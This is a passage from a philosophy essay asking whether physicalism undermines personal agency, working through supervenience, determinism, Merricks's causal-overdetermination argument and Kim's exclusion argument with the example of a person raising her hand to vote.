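# Does being purely physical threaten personal agency? Reduction, emergence and the self

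## What the worry is and the terms needed to state it

Personal agency is the capacity to do things, as opposed to having things happen in or to oneself. Physicalism is the view that everything that exists is physical or depends wholly on the physical. Some people who accept physicalism conclude that it leaves them no agency. They reason that if they are atoms and chemical reactions, then the atoms and reactions do whatever gets done, and the "I" that seemed to act does nothing or never existed.

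An earlier form of the worry concerned the soul. René Descartes held that the mind is an immaterial soul, and in 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to ask him how such a thing could move a body it had no way of touching. Most philosophers no longer believe in such a soul, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), but they face a similar puzzle about how anything mental could make a difference to a body that already runs on physical causes.

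Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA who later studied consciousness, stated the physicalist view bluntly in *The Astonishing Hypothesis* (1994). He writes in the introduction that our joys, memories, ambitions, sense of identity and free will are "no more than the behavior of a vast assembly of nerve cells" and the molecules that go with them. He expects readers to object, "I know I'm in there somewhere, looking out on the world."

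By reductionism Crick means explaining a complex system by the behaviour of its parts and their interactions, then explaining those parts the same way, as far down as necessary. He would explain the brain by its nerve cells, and a nerve cell by its ions and molecules. He stops at atoms because a chemist needs to know the charge of the nucleus but almost nothing about what is inside it. He does not think that the individual parts behave like the whole. For example, the reactivity and light absorption of benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms each bonded to a hydrogen atom, are not a simple sum of what the twelve atoms do. But chemists can use quantum mechanics to calculate both from how the atoms interact, and Crick thinks the brain's behaviour can in principle be explained in the same way. Nobody infers from the calculation that benzene does not really absorb light. Whether people should infer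 from Crick's hypothesis that they do not really act is a separate question from whether the hypothesis is true.

The chair of a meeting calls for votes in favour of a motion that Ana supports, and she raises her hand to vote. A physiologist could describe the same event without mentioning Ana or the motion: neurons fire in the motor cortex, signals run down the spinal cord, muscles shorten, and an arm goes up.

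If a neighbour had grabbed Ana's wrist and lifted it, or a spasm had jerked it upward, her arm might have followed the same path, but she would not have done anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. It gives raising one's hand as a standard example of a basic action, something a person can do without doing anything else first. Voting is non-basic, since Ana votes by raising her hand. If she also blocks the view of the man behind her, then on the conception that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson made standard, that too is something she does, even though she never meant to, because the same event is intentional under another description. The spasm is not intentional under any description. Physicalism seems to threaten this difference between the vote and the spasm.

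### How a mind relates to its atoms

Physicalists accept that there are meetings, votes and intentions. They think these depend on the physical as a printed picture's overall features depend on its dots, a comparison that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) takes from David Lewis. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and no two pictures could differ in symmetry without differing in a dot somewhere. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. For minds, it means that there is no mental difference without some physical difference, so if Ana had opposed the motion, something physical would have been different as well. Things can, however, differ physically without differing mentally. The same encyclopedia's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a washing machine and a paper bag, which differ physically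 in many ways but not mentally, since neither has a mind.

The same entry describes a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must share the original's shapes and colours, but it is still a forgery, because who painted a canvas does not supervene on the canvas. Likewise, an exact copy of Ana's arm going up in an empty room would not be a vote, because there would be no chairperson, motion or rules. A physicalist should therefore say that the vote depends on a wide stretch of the physical world, not on Ana's arm alone.

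Supervenience is a weak relation. Even a follower of Descartes can accept that, by natural law, minds never differ without some difference in bodies. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* also reports critics' objection that supervenience may only indicate that one thing determines another, without being the determining relation itself. Most philosophers think physicalism requires supervenience, and many think it requires something more.

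A realizer is the particular physical state that makes up a mental state on a given occasion, such as the pattern of neural activity that makes up Ana's wish for the motion to pass. Next week a different pattern might make up the same wish. The possibility that different physical states make up one kind of mental state is called multiple realizability. Christian List explains it with temperature in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*. Two bodies of gas can have the same temperature although their molecules are arranged differently, as long as the mean kinetic energy is the same. Similarly, different neural configurations could plausibly make up the desire for chocolate. A physicalist therefore need not hold that wanting a motion to pass is one type of brain state, just as a court's legal power over lower courts need not be one type of physical property.

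Epiphenomenalism is the view that mental states are effects of physical states and cause nothing. In Ana's case, her brain activity would cause both her intention to vote and her arm's rising, and the intention would contribute nothing to the movement. Physicalism does not include epiphenomenalism. Many people fear that physicalism leads to it, but that claim needs an argument.

### Determinism and reduction

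Determinism is a different kind of thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* entry, the world is deterministic if, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes how things go afterward. If determinism is true, the complete state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together entail that Ana's hand goes up.

People often confuse determinism with fatalism, the view that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. Even in a deterministic world, Ana may raise her hand because she favours the motion, and she would have kept it down had she thought the motion foolish. Eddy Nahmias sets out the logic in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility* (2006). Let P₀ be the actual past, L the laws, P the present state of affairs, including Ana's raised hand, and □ "necessarily". Determinism entails □((P₀ ∧ L) → P), which means that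 only this present is possible given that past and those laws. It does not entail □P, because the past and the laws could have been different. Determinism is also distinct from predictability. Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly, can follow strict laws even though no finite forecaster could predict them.

Determinism relates the state of the world at one time to its state at another, whereas reduction relates a thing to its own parts and can do so at a single moment. Either can hold without the other. If there were immaterial souls whose every thought followed earlier thoughts by strict law, there would be determinism without reduction to physics. Reduction could hold without determinism in a world made only of particles, some of which jumped at random.

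### Four threats to Ana

With the terms in place, the worry that people express as "I am only atoms" comes apart into four.

One is determinism itself: the past fixes what Ana does. She cannot change the laws of nature or the state of the world before her birth, and if these together settle that she raises her hand, it is hard to see how she could have kept it down. This threatens her freedom first of all. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint acts, though not freely, and someone could likewise grant that Ana votes while doubting that she could have done otherwise. It is also odd to think of the past as controlling her, because the fundamental physical theories that are deterministic generally work in both directions of time. The present state of the world, including Ana's raised hand, fixes the state of the world in 1900 just as firmly as the past fixes the present. Carl Hoefer, Jenann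 Ismael and Barry Loewer have each used this symmetry to argue that determinism leaves room for free agency.

Exclusion is the threat that Ana's atoms do all the causing. It starts from the completeness of the physical, the principle that every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The rising of an arm is a physical effect, and we can trace its causes back through muscle, nerve and cortex without needing anything non-physical. If those causes suffice, there seems to be nothing left for Ana's support for the motion to cause. Jaegwon Kim turned this line of thought into a formal argument. Nahmias calls what people fear here "bypassing", meaning that the action results from processes in which the agent's own thoughts, reasons and decisions play no part.

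Solving the exclusion problem may still leave another problem. Suppose that Ana's intention does cause her arm to rise. The full account is then that an intention occurs, neurons fire, muscles contract and an arm goes up. Each of these is something that happens, and Thomas Nagel, among others, has objected that such an account contains nothing that anyone does. Philosophers now call this the problem of the "disappearing agent".

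The last threat, voiced by Crick's heckler, is that there is no self. An inventory of Ana's head would include cells, chemicals and electrical activity, but no further item that was Ana. If acting requires an actor, and the actor must be such a further item, then nobody raised that hand. Derek Parfit and several Buddhist schools have defended versions of the claim that no such item exists, without drawing the despairing conclusion.

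List separates three challenges to free will, which he calls radical materialism (the view that intentional agency is a pre-scientific fiction), determinism and epiphenomenalism. He holds that free will requires alternative possibilities as well as agency and mental causation. When the question is whether Ana does anything at all, disappearance and the missing self also need to be treated as separate challenges.

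### Why chance in physics would not help

Determinism on its own implies none of the other three threats. In the world of law-governed souls, the past fixes Ana's vote, but physical causes do not suffice for it, so the exclusion threat does not arise. The heckler can also point to something in that world, namely her soul. Nor does determinism imply disappearance, because it concerns which states follow which and leaves open whether any of the transitions is somebody's doing. Getting from determinism to disappearance takes an extra premise, that no real doing could follow from earlier states by law.

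The confusion persists partly because of the pictures philosophers use. Nahmias collects several, including Carl Ginet's amusement ride, in which a car with a steering wheel follows a track. A child who turns the wheel the way the car is going anyway may believe that she is steering. The image is upsetting because the wheel does nothing, but determinism does not disconnect the wheel. The ride would be just as deterministic if the wheel worked and the driver's every turn followed from earlier events. Some careful definitions invite the same confusion. In a well-known 1975 argument that determinism rules out free will, Peter van Inwagen defined determinism by the state of the entire physical world and the laws of physics. Nahmias thinks van Inwagen's premises draw some of their appeal from the reductionist picture this wording suggests.

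Suppose determinism is false, and the state of Ana's brain gives her arm an 80 percent chance of going up, with nothing else determining whether it does. Exclusion still applies, because its defenders can weaken the completeness principle to allow probabilistic physical causes. The brain state sets the chance at 80 percent, and her support for the motion does not change it. Disappearance still applies too, since a neuron firing by chance is as much a happening as one firing by necessity, and indeterminism adds nothing to the list of things in Ana's head. Nahmias points out that if epiphenomenalism threatened agency equally in an indeterministic world, determinism could not be the source of the threat.

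This matters because physics has not settled whether determinism is true. A photon that meets a half-silvered mirror has a 50 percent chance of passing through, and on the standard Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing earlier determines the outcome. But the theory's central equation, the Schrödinger equation, is deterministic, and some interpretations hold that it always applies. David Bohm's 1952 version gives every particle a definite path and matches the standard predictions of non-relativistic quantum mechanics. Even if quantum physics turns out to be indeterministic, that would bear on only one of Ana's four problems.

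### Where the replies break in

Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if the past has fixed it. List instead denies that determinism among particles carries over to persons, whose options he describes at a higher level.

The replies to exclusion divide according to which of its assumptions they reject:

- Identity theorists deny that Ana's intention and the activity in her brain are two things. There is then a single cause, and the physical one cannot crowd out the mental one.
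- Difference-making theorists, List among them, deny that a sufficient physical cause rules out a higher-level one. Her hand would have stayed down without the intention, and would have gone up even if slightly different neurons had realized it.
- Strong emergentists deny the completeness of the physical. They hold that some wholes have causal powers which their physical basis lacks.
- A few dualists, such as Eugene Mills, accept completeness and deny that it is absurd for actions to have two sufficient causes as a matter of course.

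Epiphenomenalists reject none of these assumptions and accept the conclusion.

The most widely held reply to disappearance is the event-causal one. Its defenders say the list includes doings as well as happenings, because an arm's rising is a doing when the agent's own desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. Agent-causal theorists say the list is incomplete because it leaves out Ana herself, who causes the movement as a whole person. Volitionists also think the list is incomplete, and add uncaused acts of will to it. Dual-standpoint theorists say that no theoretical description can capture agency, which is apparent only to someone deciding what to do.

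Some philosophers respond to the threat that there is no self by saying that Ana is the living human being whose cells the inventory lists, so she never had to be an extra item in it. Others concede that there is no self of the kind the heckler wanted, but deny that raising a hand requires one.

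## What it means to be nothing over and above atoms

Physicalists often say that a person is "nothing over and above" her atoms. Philosophers have read the phrase in at least four ways, and what a physicalist must accept about Ana depends on the reading.

On one reading, Ana is identical to her atoms, which in the logical sense means that everything true of her is true of them. But Ana is one thing and her atoms are many. Trenton Merricks (2003), in *Précis of Objects and Persons*, denies that a single statue could be identical with its many atoms, and the same point applies to a person. Her atoms also come and go as she eats and breathes, while she remains Ana. An identity theorist can instead say that she is a living human body, whichever atoms make it up at the moment. Token physicalism generalizes this claim, holding that every particular thing is a physical particular. As the Stanford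 Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this leaves room for a kind of dualism on which Ana is a physical thing but her decisions are wholly non-physical features of it. Type physicalism rules this out by identifying every property with a physical one. Neither version takes anything away from Ana, because if she is that body and she decides, then that body decides.

On a second reading, to be nothing over and above atoms is to be composed of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) gives the usual definition: some things compose y if they are parts of y, no two of them overlap, and every part of y overlaps at least one of them. If atoms compose Ana, they make up all of her, so she has no soul among her parts. The definition does not cover what she can do.

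Supervenience is too weak to capture what "nothing over and above" means, even if the link between mind and body holds with absolute necessity and not just by natural law. Kit Fine's example is Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. If Socrates exists, the set must exist too, yet a set is a very different sort of thing from a man. In the same way, Ana's decision could necessarily accompany her brain activity and still be non-physical.

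Many physicalists now use grounding as a stronger relation. Some facts ground another when it holds in virtue of them. For example, a meeting has a quorum in virtue of twelve members being in the room. On this view, Ana decides in virtue of what her atoms and some of her surroundings are doing. Andrew Melnyk prefers realization, on which a mental state is roughly whatever plays a certain role, and a physical state plays it. His *Grounding And The Formulation Of Physicalism* treats grounding as another candidate alongside composition and realization, not as a family that includes them. Physicalists who use either relation to explain Ana's deciding have already granted that she decides, because a fact that does not obtain cannot hold in virtue of anything.

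So none of the readings means that Ana does not exist. The claim that there are no statues, tables or people is called eliminativism, and it needs a separate argument.

### Atoms that do not decide

People who say "I'm only atoms, so I don't really decide anything" seem to reason like this:

1. Ana consists only of atoms.
2. Atoms do not decide anything.
3. So Ana does not decide anything.

If the claim that atoms do not decide is about atoms one at a time, it is surely true, but it does not follow that Ana, who is made of atoms, does not decide. That inference commits the fallacy of composition, which is to infer that a whole has or lacks a feature because each of its parts has or lacks it. None of Ana's atoms weighs even a gram, but she weighs sixty kilograms. None of them is alive, so the same reasoning would imply that she is not alive.

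Some inferences from parts to wholes are safe. If every tile is in Vienna, so is the floor. Someone who argues that Ana can't decide because none of her atoms can therefore needs a premise that makes deciding more like location than weight. The obvious candidate is that a thing can decide only if some part of it decides. But that part would need a deciding part of its own, and so on forever, unless the series stopped at a decider with no parts, which is very nearly Descartes's soul. Someone who has accepted that Ana consists of atoms would need a strong reason to believe that deciding requires such a soul.

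Immanuel Kant rejected the argument that thinking requires an indivisible subject, but in the *Critique of Pure Reason* he reported a good reason for it. If the words of a verse are divided among several people, one word each, nobody thinks the whole verse. The example shows that scattering the pieces of a thought among many things is not enough to produce the thought. But the people in it pass nothing to one another, whereas Ana's neurons constantly signal one another, so the example leaves open whether some arrangement of interacting parts can think.

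Another way to repair the inference is to read "atoms do not decide" as a claim about Ana's atoms taken together, arranged and interacting as they are. Anyone who also thinks that Ana does nothing beyond what those atoms jointly do can then validly conclude that she does not decide. But if Ana does decide, then her atoms, taken together, either decide or make up something that does. So only someone who already doubts that she decides would accept the claim on this reading. I suspect the argument seems convincing mostly because people confuse the two readings. The claim about single atoms is plausible, but the argument needs the claim about all of them together.

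### What physicists kept and what they dropped

Ana's deciding would still be in trouble if a physical explanation gave us reason to stop believing in it, as the physics of heat did with caloric. In the late eighteenth century many chemists, including Antoine Lavoisier, took heat to be caloric, a weightless fluid that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones and could not be created or destroyed. In the 1790s Count Rumford bored cannon with a blunt tool at the Munich arsenal and found that the friction produced heat for as long as the horses kept turning the machine. A fluid stored in the metal should have run out. In the 1840s James Joule showed that a given amount of mechanical work always produced the same amount of warming. Physicists then explained heat by molecular motion and stopped believing in caloric.

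The history of heat includes both kinds of reduction. Conservative reduction explains a thing by its parts and keeps the thing. Heat was reduced in this way, so it is still true that fires warm hands. Eliminative reduction explains the appearances so well without the supposed thing that nobody has reason to believe in it any longer. This happened to caloric, the fluid that heat was once thought to be. Caloric was eliminated even though a theory that assumed it had made successful predictions. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on the efficiency of heat engines while treating heat as a fluid that is never used up, and the limit still stands.

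Something from the old account survived if anything in the new one did the job people had given it. Heat was whatever melts ice, expands mercury and passes from hot bodies to cold, and molecular motion does all of that. Caloric was supposed to be a conserved fluid, and a cannon barrel contains no such fluid.

Around 1891 Hans Driesch separated the cells of sea urchin embryos at the two-cell stage, and each half grew into a small but complete larva. He thought no machine could do that when cut in two, and he came to believe that a non-physical factor, a vital force, steered development. Biologists have since explained such development by genes and signals between cells. They stopped believing in a vital force but still accept that things are alive, because they had always used "living thing" to mean something that grows, feeds and reproduces.

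Solidity is a harder case, because the distinguished physicist Arthur Eddington thought physics had ruled it out. He opened *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928) by saying that he had sat down to write at two tables. One was the familiar, substantial table, and the other was the table of physics, which was mostly empty space with electric charges rushing about in it. He took physics to have shown that only the second was really there. Susan Stebbing replied in *Philosophy and the Physicists* (1937) that there was one table and two ways of describing it. She also asked what "solid" could mean if a plank was not solid, since people learn the word from things like planks, in contrast to things that give way underfoot.

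Stebbing's appeal to how people learn a word cannot be the whole answer. People once learned "witch" by having particular women pointed out to them, yet none of those women was a witch, because the word implied a false theory about what they could do. Her reply works for planks because "solid" mostly implies no such theory. People want a solid floor to hold them up, and the forces between electrons explain how it does. Anyone who also believed that a floor fills its space without gaps has had to give up that belief, but can still call the floor solid.

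Whether Ana decides therefore depends on what "deciding" describes. If to decide is to weigh considerations and settle on a course that then guides one's movements, something in or about her may well do that, and a neuroscientist who found out how would be explaining her decision. If deciding also has to be the act of an immaterial thing, we should drop that requirement, as biologists dropped the vital force. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that we might have to give up much more. He treated everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a theory, complained that it had barely improved since the ancient Greeks and explained little about sleep, learning or mental illness, and suggested that neuroscience might replace it. He was asking the right kind of question, since a theory can fail so badly that we stop believing in the things it describes. But the chair who knows that Ana supports the motion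 can predict that her hand will go up, which no physiologist can yet do from her neurons, and a theory that predicts votes so well is unlikely to be abandoned as the theory of caloric was.

### Hands and fingers

John Keats complained in *Lamia* that philosophy would empty the air of its haunts and the mine of its gnomes, and unweave the rainbow. The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that science explained the rainbow, which is still there, but explained the gnomes away. His test is whether the thing itself is part of the best explanation of why people believe in it. A man believes he is wearing socks because light bounces off his socks, but no lake helps explain why a traveller sees one in a desert mirage.

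In *Hand vs. Fingers*, Yudkowsky (2008) mocks the idea that a whole is something over and above its parts. He imagines scientists who measure the force that each finger, the thumb and the palm exert on a cup, find no force left over, and conclude that the hand exerts none. Nobody would believe this, because anyone can see that the fingers, thumb and palm are the hand. In *Thou Art Physics* (2008), he suggests that people make the same mistake about themselves. They picture "Me" and "Physics" as competing causes of the future, so that whatever physics determines, they do not, when they should picture themselves as part of physics. The mistake is easy to make because nobody can visualise atoms making up a person as they can visualise fingers making up a hand.

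Richard Chappell, a philosopher, objected in the comments on *Hand vs. Fingers* that "hand" simply means fingers, thumb and palm together, whereas "consciousness" does not mean any arrangement of neurons, and we can make sense of neurons firing without any experience. Yudkowsky answered that what a person can conceive depends on what he knows, but granted that a bare assertion that mind is brain ought to feel unsatisfying until somebody supplies the reduction. Until then, the hand illustrates what physicalists expect to find but is not evidence that they will find it. The analogy fits deciding better than the feel of an experience, because what makes something a decision is largely what it does.

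Daniel Dennett had already named a related vice in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He approves of explaining everything without miracles, but calls reductionism greedy when people skip whole levels of theory in their hurry to explain. One of his comic examples is a treatise on the role of oxygen atoms in supply-side economics. A physiologist who reports that neurons fired and an arm went up becomes greedy only by adding that the motion and Ana's opinion of it played no part. Someone who skips levels in this way would also be unable to explain why thirty different arms went up at the same moment.

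### Merricks and the missing baseball

Merricks takes the joke about the hand seriously. In *Objects and Persons* (2001) he argues that there are no statues, chairs, rocks or planets. There are only atoms "arranged statuewise", meaning roughly that they would compose a statue if there were statues. His chief example is a baseball that breaks a window:

1. The baseball, if it exists, is causally irrelevant to whether its atoms, acting together, shatter the window.
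2. Those atoms, acting together, do shatter it.
3. The shattering does not have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So the baseball, if it exists, does not shatter the window.

Merricks calls the baseball "causally irrelevant," meaning that it is not one of the atoms, does not act alongside them, does not cause them to break the window, and is not a means by which they break it. The same reasoning applies to everything else a baseball might do, which would leave it with no causal powers. Merricks holds that large physical objects exist only if they have such powers.

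This is a much better argument than the one about atoms that do not decide, and it does not commit the fallacy of composition. Merricks grants that a whole can have features its parts lack. When Jonathan Lowe objected that a statue has a mass that none of its atoms has, and so a power they lack, Merricks (2003), in *Replies*, agreed about the mass but denied that it helps Lowe's case. The supposed object made up of Lowe's left foot and the Eiffel Tower would also have its own mass, yet it would cause nothing beyond what the foot and the tower cause together.

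Merricks also argues that seeing a statue is not good evidence that statues exist. Suppose someone believes that the dog next door and the tree in the yard together make up a third object. Hearing barking and creaking gives him no reason to believe in it, because he would hear the same sounds if there were only a dog and a tree. Merricks thinks seeing a statue is no better evidence for statues, since the atoms would look the same if they didn't make up a statue. Yudkowsky's test therefore can't settle the matter, because Merricks disputes that the baseball is part of the best explanation of our belief in baseballs.

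Merricks thinks that Ana exists and is a human organism, because conscious beings cause things that their atoms do not. He considers all of a person's atoms except those in the left index finger. While the finger is attached, he says, these atoms do not compose a conscious being, or there would be two conscious beings in one chair. If the finger is destroyed and the other atoms stay exactly as they were, they do compose a conscious being, the person who has lost a finger. So the same atoms in the same arrangement compose a conscious being only once the finger is gone. Merricks thinks that whether a thing is conscious depends on how it is in itself and not on its surroundings, so he concludes that consciousness does not supervene on atoms and their arrangement. He can then say that Ana's conscious states make their own causal contribution, including some control over her atoms.

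A physicalist cannot accept Merricks's exemption, because it requires giving up the supervenience of the mental on the microphysical, and with it the completeness of the physical. Someone who accepts his case against baseballs and keeps physicalism has no obvious way to avoid the same conclusion about Ana.

Theodore Sider and Cian Dorr resist the finger argument by making consciousness depend partly on what surrounds a thing. On Sider's proposal, a person's atoms minus those of a finger meet every other requirement for consciousness, but they are not conscious because they belong to a larger thing that also meets those requirements. Similarly, a house minus one brick is not a second house inside the first. Merricks replies that if these smaller collections of atoms have experiences, there are now millions of conscious beings where he is. If they have none, a single atom in a finger can determine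 whether something is conscious. But Dorr points out that Merricks's own position has an awkward consequence too, since it implies that a world could match ours atom for atom and still contain a second conscious being in Ana's chair. Merricks accepts this and says we know that our world is not like that, even if we cannot explain how we know.

### Why a whole need not compete with its parts

Most critics attack an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that a baseball and its atoms would be two separate causes. Sider (2003), in *What's So Bad about Overdetermination?*, asks what is supposed to be wrong with saying that both broke the window. On the familiar theories of causation, both are causes. For instance, the shattering depends on both the baseball and the atoms, and each makes it more likely. The atoms could exclude the baseball if causation were a kind of fluid that they used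 up first, but nobody defends a theory like that.

Another complaint is that it would be an incredible coincidence for so many effects to have two causes. Someone who believed that two independent gunmen were behind every shooting would have to explain how they always manage to fire at the same moment. A baseball and its atoms involve no such coincidence. Sider says that atoms arranged and stuck together in the right way necessarily compose a baseball, so the two could hardly fail to arrive together.

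Beebee (2017), in *Ontology and Overdetermination*, makes a similar point about evidence. When a vampire has a stake through his heart, an investigator needs further evidence, such as a silver bullet, to conclude that someone also shot him, because a shooting would be a second, independent causal process. A glove and the leather, lining and thread that compose it involve only one causal process. If those materials keep a hand warm and compose a glove, it follows that the glove keeps the hand warm, and there is nothing further to investigate. Merricks treats the lack of extra evidence for the glove as a reason for doubt, but Beebee thinks the demand for such evidence makes sense only where the causes are independent.

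Merricks replies that, other things being equal, a theory without systematic double causation is better than one with it. His example is a dualist who says that souls and brains each separately produce every brain state. Removing the duplication would improve that theory, but the example gives him weak support, because souls and brains are independent causes of the kind that critics say baseballs and atoms are not. His appeal to simplicity is stronger. If atoms suffice, why believe in baseballs as well? Sider grants that this undermines one argument for baseballs, the argument that we need them to explain what we see. But it is not an argument that baseballs don't exist.

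Merricks gives the example of a child who weighs forty pounds standing on a scale. Her smallest parts also weigh forty pounds in total, so why does the scale not read eighty? Merricks suggests that only the weights of the smallest parts have any effect. It seems simpler to say that the child's weight already includes theirs, so adding the two counts the same forty pounds twice. In the same way, once we have added up everything Ana's atoms do when her arm rises, we have already counted what Ana does, and we should not expect to find a further contribution from her.

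This answer works for Ana and her atoms because they are parts of her. Her support for the motion does not have neurons as parts, and the activity of her neurons is not part of it in any straightforward sense. Sider notices the difference in a footnote. He says that if mental properties really are irreducible to physical ones, we need to explain why there are any regular patterns among mental properties at all. He is unsure how much force this worry has against mental causes, but he sees no parallel worry about baseballs.

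## The argument that physical causes leave the mind no work

Jaegwon Kim's argument concerns Ana's support for the motion and the neural activity that realizes it, a pair to which reasoning about wholes and parts does not easily apply. Kim directed the argument at nonreductive physicalists, who hold that mental properties depend on physical ones but are not identical to any of them. Their position is attractive because it keeps the mind within the physical world and still leaves psychologists something of their own to study.

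Kim developed the argument in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and presents it again in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), where he explains why he thinks it matters. If mental states cause nothing, nobody's desires or decisions ever move a limb. Knowledge would suffer too, because reasoning requires some beliefs to cause others. He therefore considers the problem more serious than determinism, which threatens only agency, or scepticism, which threatens only knowledge.

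### From judgment to decision to movement

Suppose that Ana listens to the debate, judges that the motion is a good one and decides to raise her hand. Kim's argument then needs four letters:

- M is her judgment that the motion is good.
- P is the neural activity that realizes the judgment.
- M* is her decision to raise her hand.
- P* is the neural activity that realizes the decision.

Anyone would say that Ana's judgment led to her decision, so M caused M*. But M* supervenes on P*, so once P* occurs, Ana has made the decision, whatever came before. There seem to be two answers to why she made it: she judged the motion good, and P* occurred. Kim thinks both can be right only if M caused M* by causing P*. He finds this plausible in general. To make a painting more cheerful, a painter has to change the paint, and to get rid of a headache, one has to change something in the brain. The conclusion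 of the first stage is that one mental state can cause another only by causing something physical.

In the second stage Kim asks what M contributes to P*. M has a physical basis, P, which also looks like a cause of P*. P is sufficient for M, and M is assumed to be sufficient for P*, so P is sufficient for P*. P* then has two sufficient causes at the same moment. Nonreductive physicalists hold that M and P are distinct, so the exclusion principle applies and one of them must be rejected as a cause. Kim rejects M. If he rejected P instead, P* would still need a physical cause at that moment, by the completeness of the physical, which he calls closure, and he would face the same choice again.

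On this view, P causes P*, while M and M* only accompany them. Decisions still regularly follow judgments, but Kim compares the sequence to the successive shadows of a moving car, where the earlier shadow does not produce the later one. The argument about the step from decision to movement is shorter. The rising of Ana's arm is already physical, so only the second stage of the argument is needed. P* is sufficient to make the muscles contract, leaving nothing for M* to cause.

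Kim believes that judgments and decisions have effects. He also thinks that four claims together rule out mental causation: completeness, the exclusion principle, supervenience, and the claim that mental properties are not identical to physical ones. He therefore gives up the last claim. *Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument* (Mendola, 2022) states the argument's conclusion: if physicalism is true, mental properties have effects only when they are identical to physical properties.

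Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The "Supervenience Argument"*, formalized the argument and found that it needs more than those four claims. Kim also has to assume that whatever a cause supervenes on is itself a cause of the same effect. Given that assumption, the exclusion principle rules out M as a cause without any need for completeness. Kim must also assume that having one property is never the same event as having another, because the irreducibility claim is about properties and the exclusion principle is about events. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri object that this assumption begs the question, and they have a point, because many nonreductive physicalists have held that a single event can have both a mental and a physical property.

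M and P might also both be causes, as when lightning strikes a house at the moment a lit match lands in the rubbish. Kim answers that true double causation requires independent causes, and that M and P are not independent because one supervenes on the other. This is correct, but the same lack of independence led Sider and Beebee to say that a baseball and its atoms do not compete, so it hardly shows that M and P do.

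Kim also argues that if M and P each sufficed, then in a world without P but otherwise as much like ours as possible, M would produce P* by itself, and a physical event would have no physical cause. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, supposes in reply that Cain strangled Abel. If the brothers had spent the previous ten years eating food made of different molecules of the same kinds, different molecules would have taken part in the strangling, but Abel would still have died. Similarly, in the world most like ours without P, slightly different neural activity may realize Ana's judgment, and the movement would then still have a physical cause.

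### "My brain made me do it"

The neuroscientist Sam Harris wrote in 2012 that he had not consciously chosen coffee over tea, because events in his brain had made the choice for him. List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, find a relative of Kim's argument behind remarks like this. They state it with four premises:

1. An action is free only if the agent's mental states cause it.
2. Any effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause at the same time.
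3. The agent's mental states supervene on physical states but are not identical to them.
4. An effect with a sufficient physical cause has no other cause at the same time, except in cases of true double causation.

It follows that no action is free. Suppose Ana's vote is free. Then her mental states cause it. Since the vote has a cause, it also has a sufficient physical cause. Her mental states are distinct from that physical cause but supervene on it, so this is not a case of true double causation. By the exclusion principle, her mental states do not cause the vote, which contradicts the assumption that it is free.

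The argument is about freedom, but it is easy to adapt to action. Many philosophers think that a bodily movement is an action only if the agent's mental states cause it. With that as the opening premise, the conclusion is that Ana does nothing when her arm goes up, and the vote is no more her doing than a spasm would be.

List and Menzies also give a version that assumes, instead of completeness, that a cause is sufficient for its effect. If Ana's judgment suffices for her vote, and the neural activity suffices for the judgment, then the neural activity suffices for the vote, and the exclusion principle rules out the judgment as a cause. The reasoning also works if a cause need only make its effect likely, as long as knowing exactly which neurons realize the judgment would not change the chance of the vote. A philosopher who rejected completeness but held that the mind supervenes on the brain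 would therefore still face this version.

Every way of resisting the argument has a drawback. Someone who denies that free actions need mental causes has to find another source for them in the agent. The usual candidate is causation by the agent as distinct from her mental states, an idea List and Menzies find mysterious. Denying supervenience would allow Ana's vote to have two independent causes, but the mind would then no longer be fixed by the brain. List and Menzies themselves reject the exclusion principle.

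### The evidence for completeness

The completeness of the physical is a claim about how the world happens to work, so it needs evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls one popular defence the no-gap argument. Physicists have found the causes of a great many kinds of physical event without ever having to cite a mental event as an extra cause. Their account still has gaps, but given this record, they are unlikely to need mental causes to fill them.

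Physiologists have a similar record. Motor neurons release a chemical where they meet the muscles of Ana's arm, and the fibres contract. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how an impulse travels along a squid's giant nerve fibre, using only the flow of sodium and potassium ions through the membrane. Their equations gave a speed of 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. The difference is small, and nobody has tried to explain it by a non-physical cause.

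In *Do Criminal Minds Cause Crime?* (2019), the law professor Humbach draws a much bolder conclusion from this record. He argues that neuroscientists can explain behaviour without leaving any gap for mental causes, that mental causation is therefore extremely improbable, and that criminal courts punish people on a false assumption. He grants that scientists cannot yet measure all the factors that shape behaviour, but points out that the same is true of the weather, and nobody infers that something non-physical affects it. This is a good defence of completeness, but to show that intentions cause nothing, he also needs the exclusion principle and the premise that intentions are distinct from neural activity.

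Humbach does consider the possibility that intentions are neural activity. In that case, he says, a defendant's intentions would result from causal chains that began outside him long ago, so his actions would not be his own. But this is a different worry, about determinism.

Another argument for completeness appeals to conservation laws. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, Descartes thought that the total of mass times speed stays constant in any set of bodies. On this view, the mind could still change a body's direction without changing its speed. Leibniz showed that the conserved quantity includes direction, and concluded that minds could not interfere. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz added the conservation of energy, which living things turned out to obey too. In the 1890s Max Rubner kept dogs in a chamber that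 measured the heat they gave off, and found that it closely matched the energy they got from their food.

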